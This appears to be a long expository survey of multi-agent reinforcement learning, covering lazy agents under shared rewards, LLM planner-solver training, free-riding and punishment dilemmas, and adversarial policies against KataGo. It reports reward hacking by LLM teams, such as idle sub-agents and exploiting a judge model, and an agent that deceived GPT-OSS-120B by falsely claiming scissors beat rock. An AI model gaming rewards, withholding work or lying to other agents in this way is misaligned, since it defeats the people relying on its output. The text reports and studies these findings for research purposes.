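In the pricing and trading games, one agent could gain at another's expense. Giving every member of a team the same reward removes this conflict, but after training, one member sometimes does almost all the work while another, known as a lazy agent, does almost none. This departs from rational play because an agent that withholds useful work lowers its own reward along with everyone else's. Researchers described the problem in simple grid games in 2017 and found it again in 2025 in language models trained to solve mathematics problems together.

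### What a shared reward implies

Suppose two agents can each work or idle. The team earns 10 if both work, 6 if only one does, and nothing if neither does, and each agent receives the full amount. Each agent earns more by working than by idling, whatever the other does, so idling is a dominated action.

Withholding effort can be rational when working carries a penalty that only the worker bears. For example, an agent might lose 5 by working but gain only 4 by joining a teammate that is already working. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies dilemmas of this kind. The lazy agents in this section face no such penalty.

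Agents that share a reward can still work together poorly. If a box takes two agents to lift, neither gains by trying while the other stands idle, so both standing idle is a Nash equilibrium. An agent may also be right to stay inactive if it has nothing useful to add to what its teammate is doing.

### How one agent's skill discourages another

The term "lazy agent" comes from Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They found that when a single learner controlled two agents, one could become active and the other lazy. This happens when one agent learns something useful before the other. The second agent's exploration then gets in the first one's way and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to keep still.

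Sunehag and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player football team rewarded for goals, an example they credit to Hausknecht. If the better player scores from half of its shots and the weaker one from a tenth, the team scores 0.4 fewer goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the shot to its teammate. The weaker player learns not to shoot, so it never gets the practice that might have made it a good scorer.

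This is an exploration failure like the one in Pommerman. The weaker player's best choice at its current skill is not to shoot, but if two good scorers would score more goals than one, its passivity is an artefact of learning.

When agents train independently on the team's reward, an agent that stands still while its teammate scores receives the same reward as the scorer. If it cannot observe what the teammate did, it may learn to associate standing still with the reward. Sunehag and colleagues call such rewards spurious.

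An agent that appears to contribute little is sometimes playing correctly. In the test game Checkers, one agent earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and the other earns only 1. The second agent should leave the apples alone and clear away the lemons that block its teammate's path, so judging it by the number of apples it eats would wrongly suggest that it is lazy.

### Splitting the team's value between agents

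The remedy that Sunehag and colleagues proposed is value decomposition. For two agents, the learner estimates the value of a joint action as a sum:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Training adjusts both terms so that their sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own term. If the team scores only when agent 1 reaches a goal, only agent 1's observations predict the reward. Training therefore makes the first term account for the reward, and agent 2 no longer gets credit for whatever it happened to be doing.

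Agents trained this way generally did better than those trained by either standard approach, especially when they also shared network weights. But in Fetch, a game about collecting and returning objects, agents that used decomposition without sharing weights still became lazy on a map with one corridor.

A sum also cannot represent every kind of teamwork. Suppose two agents approach each other in a corridor and earn 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing otherwise. If they try all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum predicts 0.5 for each one, so it gives neither agent a reason to prefer a side.

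*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with a neural network that can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that these methods and a later one, QTRAN, all assume that the actions that look best to the individual agents are also best for the team.

Methods designed for credit assignment are not always necessary. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, cite earlier studies in which PPO agents trained on the team's reward alone performed as well as agents trained with such methods.

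### A planner and a solver trained together

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides mathematical reasoning between two agents, a planner that decides what to do next and a solver that carries out the steps. In the multi-turn version, both agents are the same language model with different instructions, and they alternate messages. Training then rewards every turn according to whether the final answer is correct.

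Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, trained pairs in this way and found that the solver often returned blank messages or copied the planner. In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated

7!/2! = 2,520

The solver replied with a blank message, the planner declared the problem finished, and the solver answered 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The solver could have raised both agents' reward by checking the count, so sending a blank message was not a best response here.

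To measure how much each agent contributes, Zhang and colleagues hide one message from the model by blocking all attention to its words. They then compare the model's predictions for the next message with and without it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the probability of word w when the message is visible and q(w) its probability when the message is hidden. If the next word must be "yes" or "no", and hiding the message changes the probability of "yes" from 90 to 50 per cent, D is 0.37. If hiding it changes nothing, D is 0.

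A blank message has little or no influence by this measure, and so does a copy, because the original remains visible. But influence doesn't measure usefulness, since a misleading message can have a large influence and a careful check that confirms the planner's result may have very little.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the solver's influence rose slightly at the start of training, then declined steadily to nearly zero, while the planner's influence grew. The table shows the pairs' scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

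| Pair | Problems solved | Solver's influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 75.0% | Substantial |
| **Trained with the original method** | 74.4% | Much smaller than the planner's |
| **Same training, with instructions against trivial replies** | 75.6% | Larger, but below the untrained level |
| **Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method** | 78.4% | Rose during training |

The first three scores differ by at most six problems, which could be due to chance, since each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points. Training was supposed to improve the pair's answers but brought no clear benefit on this test. The differences are also too small to show that laziness made the pair worse at mathematics.

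Results from seven benchmarks give a fuller picture. These are average scores for three sizes of model, measured in billions of parameters:

| | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained pair** | 30.6 | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| **Pair trained with the original method** | 42.6 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| **Single agent trained with GRPO** | 45.7 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| **Pair trained with the new method** | 48.1 | 58.4 | 62.5 |

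The original training did improve the pairs on average, but they still did worse than one trained agent working alone.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training method, a version of GRPO for conversations. As with the haggling buyer, GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. This advantage sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the attempt. The method also divides each turn's effect by the number of turns, T, so that long conversations do not dominate.

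Suppose two attempts start with the same message from the planner. In one, the solver sends a blank reply and the conversation ends after two turns. In the other, the solver does some work and the conversation takes four turns. If both answers are correct and the replies would otherwise have equal effects, training reinforces the blank reply with a weight of 1/2 and the working reply with a weight of 1/4.

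The theorem that Zhang and colleagues prove is a general form of this comparison. If Z is the size of a turn's effect before the division, the short attempt changes the model more whenever

Z(long) / Z(short) < T(long) / T(short)

In the example, the working reply would need at least twice the effect before division to make up for the longer conversation.

They then argue that the bias towards short conversations also holds when both attempts fail, because training penalises the shorter one less. Their own inequality implies the opposite. It shows that the short attempt has the larger effect, and for a failure, a larger effect means a larger penalty. The proof compares only the sizes of the two changes, not their directions. If half the attempts in a group succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1, which gives these effects on the solver's first reply:

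| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Blank reply, 2 turns** | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| **Working reply, 4 turns** | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already analysed a similar bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, caused by dividing by the number of tokens in an answer. They found that it favours short answers among correct ones but long answers among wrong ones.

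Dividing by the number of turns does not by itself bias training toward blank replies, because the two effects can cancel out. Advantages within a group add up to zero. If blank and working replies lead to correct answers equally often, each kind has an average advantage of zero, and dividing by two or by four leaves it at zero. Each row of the table also averages zero.

It can create one if the length of a conversation depends on whether it succeeds. Suppose that working replies take four turns when they succeed but only two when they fail. Their average effect is then

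(0.25 − 0.50) / 2 = −0.125

Training would discourage working replies even though they were as accurate as blank ones. If working replies took two turns to succeed and four to fail, training would encourage them instead. Zhang and colleagues report that conversations with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter during the first 20 training steps, but they do not separate successes from failures. They are still right that training reinforces a short success more than an equally correct long one, but whether this made the solver lazy remains unproven.

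A simpler contributing cause may be that many of the problems were easy. The untrained pair already solved three quarters of the MATH500 problems, so the planner could probably work out many answers in its first message. When its answer was correct, the solver could do no better than repeat it. Training on such problems would reward copying without teaching the solver to catch the planner's mistakes. One could measure how much the pair lost through the solver's passivity by freezing a trained planner and training only the solver with it.

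Both roles in this pair use the same weights, so every update to one also changes the other. The explanation by Sunehag and colleagues, in which one agent learns first, therefore doesn't directly apply. Sharing weights reduced laziness in the grid games but did not prevent it here.

### Which remedies worked

As the simplest remedy, Zhang and colleagues told the planner not to calculate the final answer and told the solver never to send an empty reply. This only partly restored the solver's influence.

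Their full method changes the training itself. It stops dividing by the number of turns, adds a reward for messages that influence the next one, and rewards the solver for restarting when its earlier work has become a hindrance. The method averages the influence estimates over messages with similar meanings from different attempts, to make them less dependent on wording. The printed formula subtracts in an order that would reward a message for making the next one less likely, which may be a mistake.

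To score a restart, the method hides the solver's earlier messages and measures how the probability of the final answer changes. The restart is rewarded if hiding them makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong answer less likely. Zhang and colleagues added this reward because longer conversations give the solver more chances to get stuck on an early error.

They removed one change at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version to see how much each mattered. The table shows the results averaged over four benchmarks.

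| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Original** | 41.0 |
| **Full new method** | 50.0 |
| **New method, still dividing by the number of turns** | 45.0 |
| **New method without the influence reward** | 43.6 |
| **New method without restarts** | 47.2 |

Each change seems to have helped, but none accounts for the whole improvement. However, two of the benchmarks are small, and a single question on one of them is worth 3.3 points. The full method also started with an advantage, because the model was first trained on examples of restarts prepared with GPT-4o.

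These scores measure accuracy, not whether the solver was contributing. The rise in both agents' influence throughout training under the new method is more direct evidence, though some increase was expected because the method rewards agents for influence. The higher accuracy makes it more likely that the extra messages were useful and not just harder to ignore.

Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every turn with a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting that model. Their formula adds the score to a term that compares the new policy with the old one, instead of adding it to the reward, so the failure may be weak evidence about judging each turn in general.

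The solver did not recover on its own. Under the original method, the 7-billion-parameter pair's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, and a 3-billion-parameter pair collapsed after about 20. The new method kept training stable, but the researchers used it from the start, so it is unknown whether it could get a solver contributing again once it had become lazy.

### Larger teams of language models

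*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey by a different researcher with the same surname, lists lazy agents among five ways that teams of language models exploit their rewards. The other four are starting sub-agents that do no useful work, padding messages, calling tools unnecessarily, and drifting towards answers that score well with a judge built from a similar model. The survey draws on 84 selected sources and does not estimate how common each problem is.

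Attempts to fix laziness can cause several of these problems. If a team receives only one reward at the end, an agent that did nothing gets as much credit as one whose warning saved the project. Extra rewards for individual actions make credit more precise, but they give agents something new to exploit. For instance, a bonus for working in parallel can lead a coordinating agent to start sub-agents that have nothing to do.

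The survey's main example of a safeguard is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that learned to coordinate sub-agents. Its reward was

r = r(task) + λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish)

The second term rewards parallel work, and the third rewards sub-agents for completing their assignments. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the result was rewarded. Huynh and colleagues similarly used a fading bonus to get Pommerman agents to place bombs.

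The survey names two methods that address laziness or the unstable training associated with it. *Dr. MAS* (2026) normalises results separately for each agent, which makes training more stable. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) estimates an agent's contribution by removing it from a finished attempt:

credit = R(whole team) − R(team without the agent)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several steps, a team trained with this credit scored 50.76 per cent, compared with 47.00 per cent for the best comparable method without it. The share of sub-agents that helped rose from 11.03 to 12.96 per cent, and the share that did harm fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. By this measure, about 83 per cent of sub-agents still made no difference to the answer.

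Many of those sub-agents may have worked properly. If two sub-agents find the same crucial fact, removing either one leaves the answer correct, so both receive zero credit. The Shapley value, on which the method is based, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every possible smaller team. It would give each of the two half the credit, but it takes far more computation.

The best evidence that a shared reward can be enough to keep teammates contributing comes from a November 2026 study of language-model teams by Zarov and colleagues. In each team, a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists, who communicate through a message board. All the agents share one set of weights, and training gives each the same credit for the team's result. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent, and the share of attempts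 in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

A time limit may have helped, because agents working in parallel can get more done before the deadline, whereas in the conversations between planner and solver only one agent worked at a time. The benefit of teamwork was mostly speed. A single agent allowed to produce as much text as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the team's gain in accuracy, but took roughly three times as long.

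## Free-riding that rational analysis does predict

The solver that sent blank messages to its planner shared the planner's reward, so withholding useful work lowered its own reward too. When each agent has its own reward, an agent may get more reward by leaving the work to others. Free-riding can then be a best response, and agents that learn it are behaving as game theory predicts.

Game theorists call such a situation a social dilemma. In the two-player version, mutual cooperation is better for each player than either mutual defection or cooperating alone. Yet each player has a reason to defect, which may be greed, fear or, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma, both. Greed is a reason if exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with it, and fear is a reason if cooperating alone is worse than mutual defection.

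### The Odd One Out game

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. A player who chooses differently from the other two wins 1, and the others get nothing. If all three choose the same number, each gets 1/3.

Suppose the third player always chooses 0. If one of the other two matches this choice and the other does not, the one that does not match is the odd one out and wins. If neither matches, the third player wins. That leaves a two-player game, with the row player's payoff first:

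| | Other matches | Other does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Do not match** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If an agent's partner matches, the agent earns 1 by not matching and 1/3 by matching. If the partner does not match, the agent earns nothing either way. Not matching is therefore weakly dominant, but if neither agent matches, the third player wins every time.

The two could do better by agreeing that each will match with some probability m. Each would then earn

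m²/3 + m(1 − m)

on average, where the first term comes from three-way draws and the second from being the odd one out. The best value of m is 3/4, which gives each agent 3/8. But an agent that broke this agreement and never matched would earn 3/4, twice as much.

When Hughes and colleagues trained two agents with policy gradients, both tended towards never matching, and so earning nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent could gain by matching while the other never does. The outcome also depended heavily on the agents' starting policies and learning rates. One possible reason is that the game also has lopsided equilibria, in which one agent never matches and the other still does. The agent that still matches has no incentive to stop, because it earns nothing whatever it does.

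The same researchers tried a longer game in which three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins 1, and tied winners share the prize. Two players that swapped chips could win half each, but a player that received chips and gave none would do better. Always throwing chips away is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the agents quickly learned to do this, so each won a third.

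The agents could learn to give. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give the program chips, and the two shared the prize. Giving was now a best response because the program always gave chips in return.

### Why agents stop paying to punish

A group can discourage free-riding by punishing it, but punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes the resulting second-order free-rider problem, in which agents benefit from the cooperation that punishment maintains but leave the punishing to others.

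*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem with ten agents and a shared pool. A contributor gives up 1 to add 3 to the pool, which all participants divide equally. A defector takes its share without contributing. An agent can also stay out and receive 1.

If all ten contribute, each earns 2. A contribution of 1 adds 3 to the pool, but the contributor gets back only 0.3 of that, so it could gain 0.7 by defecting. If everyone defects, they all earn nothing and would do better to stay out. Once almost everyone is staying out, contributing becomes worthwhile again, because a lone participant keeps the whole pool. When Dong and colleagues trained independent learners on this game, the level of cooperation rose and fell repeatedly.

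They then added a fourth option, which was to contribute and also punish defectors. Each defector loses 2 multiplied by the share of agents that punish. If four of an agent's nine companions are punishers, defecting costs it 0.8 in punishment, more than the 0.7 it would gain. Punishment can therefore make contributing worthwhile. But if an agent shifts probability from simply contributing to punishing as well, its expected reward changes at the rate

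−k Σ dⱼ

where k is the cost of punishing, here 0.35, and the sum adds up the probabilities dⱼ that each of the other agents defects.

| Chance that each of the nine others defects | Sum | Gradient towards punishing |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 1.8 | −0.63 |
| **1%** | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 |

The paper's appendix divides this gradient by the number of agents, because the cost there depends on the share of defectors rather than their number, but the sign is the same. Punishing never earns a higher payoff than contributing without punishing, and it earns a lower one whenever someone might defect, so it is weakly dominated, like refusing low offers in the ultimatum game. In Dong and colleagues' calculations, contributors replaced punishers, and defectors replaced contributors, whatever the initial mix of the population.

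The formula holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, but an agent might gain from punishing if the punishment made others contribute more later. When Dong and colleagues included one step of learning by the others, they found that the gradient could point either way, depending on the learning rate.

### Punishing those who do not punish

One remedy is a metanorm, a rule for responding to violations of another rule. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, 2025) describes a version in which agents punish both defectors and agents that fail to punish defectors. Dong and colleagues tried this in the pool game. An agent that contributes without punishing loses 1.8 if all nine of its companions enforce the metanorm. Stable cooperation became possible, though only one of the three runs they show reached it.

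This solution relies on the game combining both kinds of punishment in a single action. If agents could choose them separately, they could punish defectors but leave it to others to punish agents that don't punish defectors.

Dong and colleagues' remedy changes how the agents learn. It encourages agents that behave alike to reward and punish alike, a tendency known as homophily. In the pool game, contributors and punishers both contribute, so the method pulls whichever group is in the minority towards the majority's behaviour. If most of the others punish, and an agent punishes 80 per cent of the time and contributes without punishing the rest of the time, homophily at the strength they used adds 0.08 to that agent's gradient towards punishing. This outweighs the −0.03 in the table's second row.

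Populations that started with enough punishers kept cooperating. But punishing still slightly reduces an agent's payoff whenever a defector appears, so an agent could get a higher payoff by contributing without punishing. The stable punishment is a learning artefact that the researchers introduced deliberately.

They also tested the method in Cleanup, a grid game in which agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, which earns nothing. Agents could reward or punish each other by giving up a tenth of what the recipient gained or lost. In a game with five agents, some learned to reward those that cleaned, while others ate apples without rewarding the cleaners. The team's total reward fluctuated between about 2 million and 3.3 million steps into training. Homophily then took effect, and the group settled into three agents that ate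 apples and rewarded the two that cleaned. Without homophily, the method did worse than every alternative tested in Cleanup with five and ten agents.

### Agents that learn to give incentives

Agents could also reward others for cooperating, but this is hard to discover with standard reinforcement learning. Yang, Li and colleagues explain why in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), using a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent can get a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, which opens only if the other pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 for moving to the lever, so neither has an incentive to pull it.

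Suppose the first agent gives the second agent 2 units of its own reward for pulling the lever. This changes the second agent's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes. Standard training credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so it treats giving the reward away as a pure loss.

Yang and colleagues gave each agent a separate incentive function, a neural network that sets how much the agent rewards the others for their actions. After the others have learned from these rewards, the agent measures how its own reward has changed and adjusts the function accordingly, so it learns to reward behaviour that later benefits it.

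Agents using this method came close to the maximum combined reward of 9 in the two-player Escape Room, and close to the maximum of 8 in a three-player version that needs two agents at the lever. Ordinary policy-gradient agents ended with a negative total. Agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

Yang and colleagues also proved that two of their agents learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. An agent moves towards cooperation once the incentive it receives for cooperating exceeds the incentive it receives for defecting by more than 1. The proof leaves out what the giver loses by providing these incentives. The giver would still benefit here, since it would give up slightly more than 1 to gain 2 from the other's cooperation.

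In other games, if the penalty for giving incentives is too large at the start, agents stop giving them before they learn what the incentives achieve. In Cleanup, the researchers therefore multiplied the penalty by one ten-thousandth in the giver's objective. Larger groups bring back the second-order problem, because each agent can wait for someone else to give the incentives. Dong and colleagues found that agents using this method learned to cooperate in Cleanup in groups of three, but that the method was less effective in larger groups.

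### Language models that become greedy

Language models start reinforcement learning with habits learned from human text, which might protect them from this outcome. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using GRPO to train small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves, rewarding each agent only for its own score.

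One of their three games was the standard prisoner's dilemma, played for ten rounds with the actions renamed A and B. In another, called Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent has a rock, paper or scissors hand that the other can't see. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other at 1. They exchange messages, then each states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they divide the coins in proportion to their demands.

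If the agent that values the coins less asks for nothing, the pair earns 100 in total, an average of 50 each. If both demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. In a single round, demanding everything is always the best response. The agent that values the coins less would lose only 5 by asking for nothing, but its partner would get all the benefit.

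Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them cooperated somewhat at first and then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split and a similar game without messages, Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would, then their earnings fell to the greedy level. Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents truthfully told each other which hand they held and then demanded all the coins.

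Here, training removed cooperation that departed from the one-round prediction, whereas in most of the earlier cases training produced the departure from rational play.

### Whether greed is the only rational outcome

The agents played ten rounds, so the one-round prediction is not the only possible benchmark. If both know which round is last, backward induction predicts defection throughout. Neither has a reason to cooperate in round ten, so neither can reward the other for cooperating in round nine, and so on back to the start. If they do not know when the game will end, cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

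Even with exactly ten rounds, the best policy depends on the partner. The table shows an agent's total discounted payoff in the standard prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, the discount factor that Piche and colleagues used for this game.

| Agent's policy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 19.5 | 0 |
| **Cooperate, then defect in round ten** | 20.3 | 0.4 |
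| **Tit-for-tat** | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| **Always defect** | 10.5 | 6.5 |

Greed is the best response to a greedy opponent, but against tit-for-tat it earns only about half as much as cooperation. The trained pairs may therefore have been in equilibrium, but if the number of rounds was uncertain, it was one of the worst equilibria available. Piche and colleagues report that training with a random number of rounds made no difference.

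A likely reason is that the untrained models cooperated without consistently retaliating. Defecting against a partner that cooperates regardless gains 2 in every round, so training reinforces defection before either agent has learned to deter it. Agents can later learn to deter it, as Q-learners did when they learned to punish price cuts.

Piche and colleagues got language models past it with a method called Advantage Alignment. GRPO reinforces an action according to its advantage over comparable games. The new method adds a second term:

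A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds]

where A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is its partner's, and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, the term reinforces actions that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt its partner. This encourages the agent to reciprocate.

The table shows average rewards per round for Qwen2.5-7B playing against itself. In the third game, the one without messages, agents divide hats, books and balls.

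| | Both greedy | Trained without the added term | Trained with it | Both fully cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| **Trust-and-Split** | 27.5 | 29.0 | 41.3 | 50 |
| **Hats, books and balls** | 82.5 | 83.5 | 111.4 | 127.5 |

To find the best response to these agents, the researchers froze them and trained new agents against them with ordinary GRPO. The new agents learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit the larger model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

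The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down.

### Contracts that make cooperation pay

Reciprocity depends on agents' uncertain expectations of each other. A contract can remove that uncertainty by changing the rewards before play begins. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and the rule takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The agents can still choose any action afterwards.

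Their example is the same prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used. Under the contract, a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, no contract** | −1 | −3 |
| **Defect, no contract** | 0 | −2 |
| **Cooperate, with contract** | −1 | −1.5 |
| **Defect, with contract** | −1.5 | −2 |

With the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Signing is also rational, because both agents then cooperate and get −1 instead of defecting and getting −2. A voluntary gift after the round would not work, because a selfish agent has no reason to give one once the other has acted. The contract also avoids the second-order dilemma, because the environment makes the transfers and no agent has to give up reward to enforce cooperation.

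Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. The gain may be divided very unequally, because the proposer can offer terms that leave the others no better off than without a contract and keep the whole improvement. The guarantee can fail if more than one agent may propose contracts.

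In their experiments, agents with contracts reached full cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas with two, four and eight players, while agents trained separately or allowed only to give gifts did not. Standard training was less successful in Cleanup with four or eight agents, where a contract rewarded agents for each piece of waste they cleared. Results improved when agents first learned to act under randomly chosen contracts and only then learned which ones to propose and accept.

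Agents may also fail to learn that contracts are worth signing. Hughes and colleagues added contracts to their chip game, with a penalty of 1 for an agent that failed to keep its promise within six steps. Agents that still act at random often break their promises, so they learn to avoid contracts before they can fulfil them, much as Pommerman agents give up bombs before they can escape the explosion. The researchers solved this by making agents offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first signed agreements to throw their chips away, and later learned to sign agreements to swap them.

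## Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Rational play is easier to define in a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, because the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. A rational player can guarantee that no opponent beats it on average. Some programs trained by self-play fall far short of this. Simulated runners lose to opponents that lie on the ground, and KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, has lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

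### The minimax benchmark

A player's minimax value is the highest average payoff that it can guarantee whatever its opponent does:

v = max_π min_σ u(π, σ)

where π is the player's policy, σ is the opponent's, and u is the player's expected payoff. A minimax policy guarantees v. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing each move a third of the time. A player that chooses rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time loses 0.25 per round to an opponent that always plays paper. That loss is the policy's exploitability, or how far its payoff against the worst possible opponent falls below v.

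In Fruit Market or the pricing games, a bad result for one agent could still be an equilibrium outcome. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, a given player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium. If the rules treat both players alike, or the players take each side equally often, a minimax player scores at least half on average. If an opponent wins more than half of its games against a player, that player is departing from minimax play, and the excess over half is a lower bound on the size of that departure.

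A very strong opponent would expose the departure from rational play just as well, but a loss to a weak opponent must come from a specific flaw rather than a general lack of skill.

### Opponents that fall over or kneel

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for such flaws in simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play against older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one robot's policy and used PPO to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. Littman had used the same best-response training on his soccer agents.

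In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker from the original training won 47 per cent of games, while the new opponent won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then kept the runner from seeing its opponent by fixing the opponent's apparent position at a typical starting value. The table shows how often each opponent won.

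| | Runner sees its opponent | Runner does not see its opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Original blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **New opponent** | 86% | 1% |

The runner did far better against the new opponent when it could not see that opponent. Seeing the opponent could not have hurt a runner that was playing a best response, because it could have ignored what it saw. The opponent was therefore winning because its posture affected the runner's policy, not by getting in the way. Inactivity alone was not enough, since an opponent that exerted no force won less than 1 per cent of games.

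The two sides have different tasks in this game, so its minimax value is unknown. But the result proves that the original pair was not in equilibrium, because the blocker could have raised its win rate by at least 39 percentage points.

In a sumo game, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the new opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the kneeling opponent won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. Both wrestlers have the same task, so the victim that lost 62 per cent of games was still exploitable.

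Further training protected the runner only against the opponent it had trained with, whose win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained another opponent against the improved runner. This new opponent won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger program might not have had the same weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

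Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it improves on both by searching through possible continuations. Visits per move measure how much it searches.

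Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained an adversary that started with random network weights. The adversary played only against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more.

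The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules used to train KataGo gave it no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stranded stones. When the researchers blocked early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. It found a different weakness, which also worked against the original KataGo:

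| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| **None** | 100% |
| **4,096 visits per move** | 97.3% |
| **1 million visits per move** | 82% |
| **10 million visits per move** | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search makes it harder to beat, but this is not a practical defence, because a single move at 10 million visits takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

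If the players take each colour equally often, the adversary's 97.3 per cent win rate puts KataGo at least 47 percentage points below the minimax benchmark. Two copies of KataGo playing each other are also far from equilibrium, because each wins half of the games but either could win about 97 per cent by switching to the adversary's policy. Some departure from perfect play was inevitable, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. The researchers were surprised that they could find such a large one with about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute.

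### Capturing a ring of stones

The second adversary wins by letting KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then encircles from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

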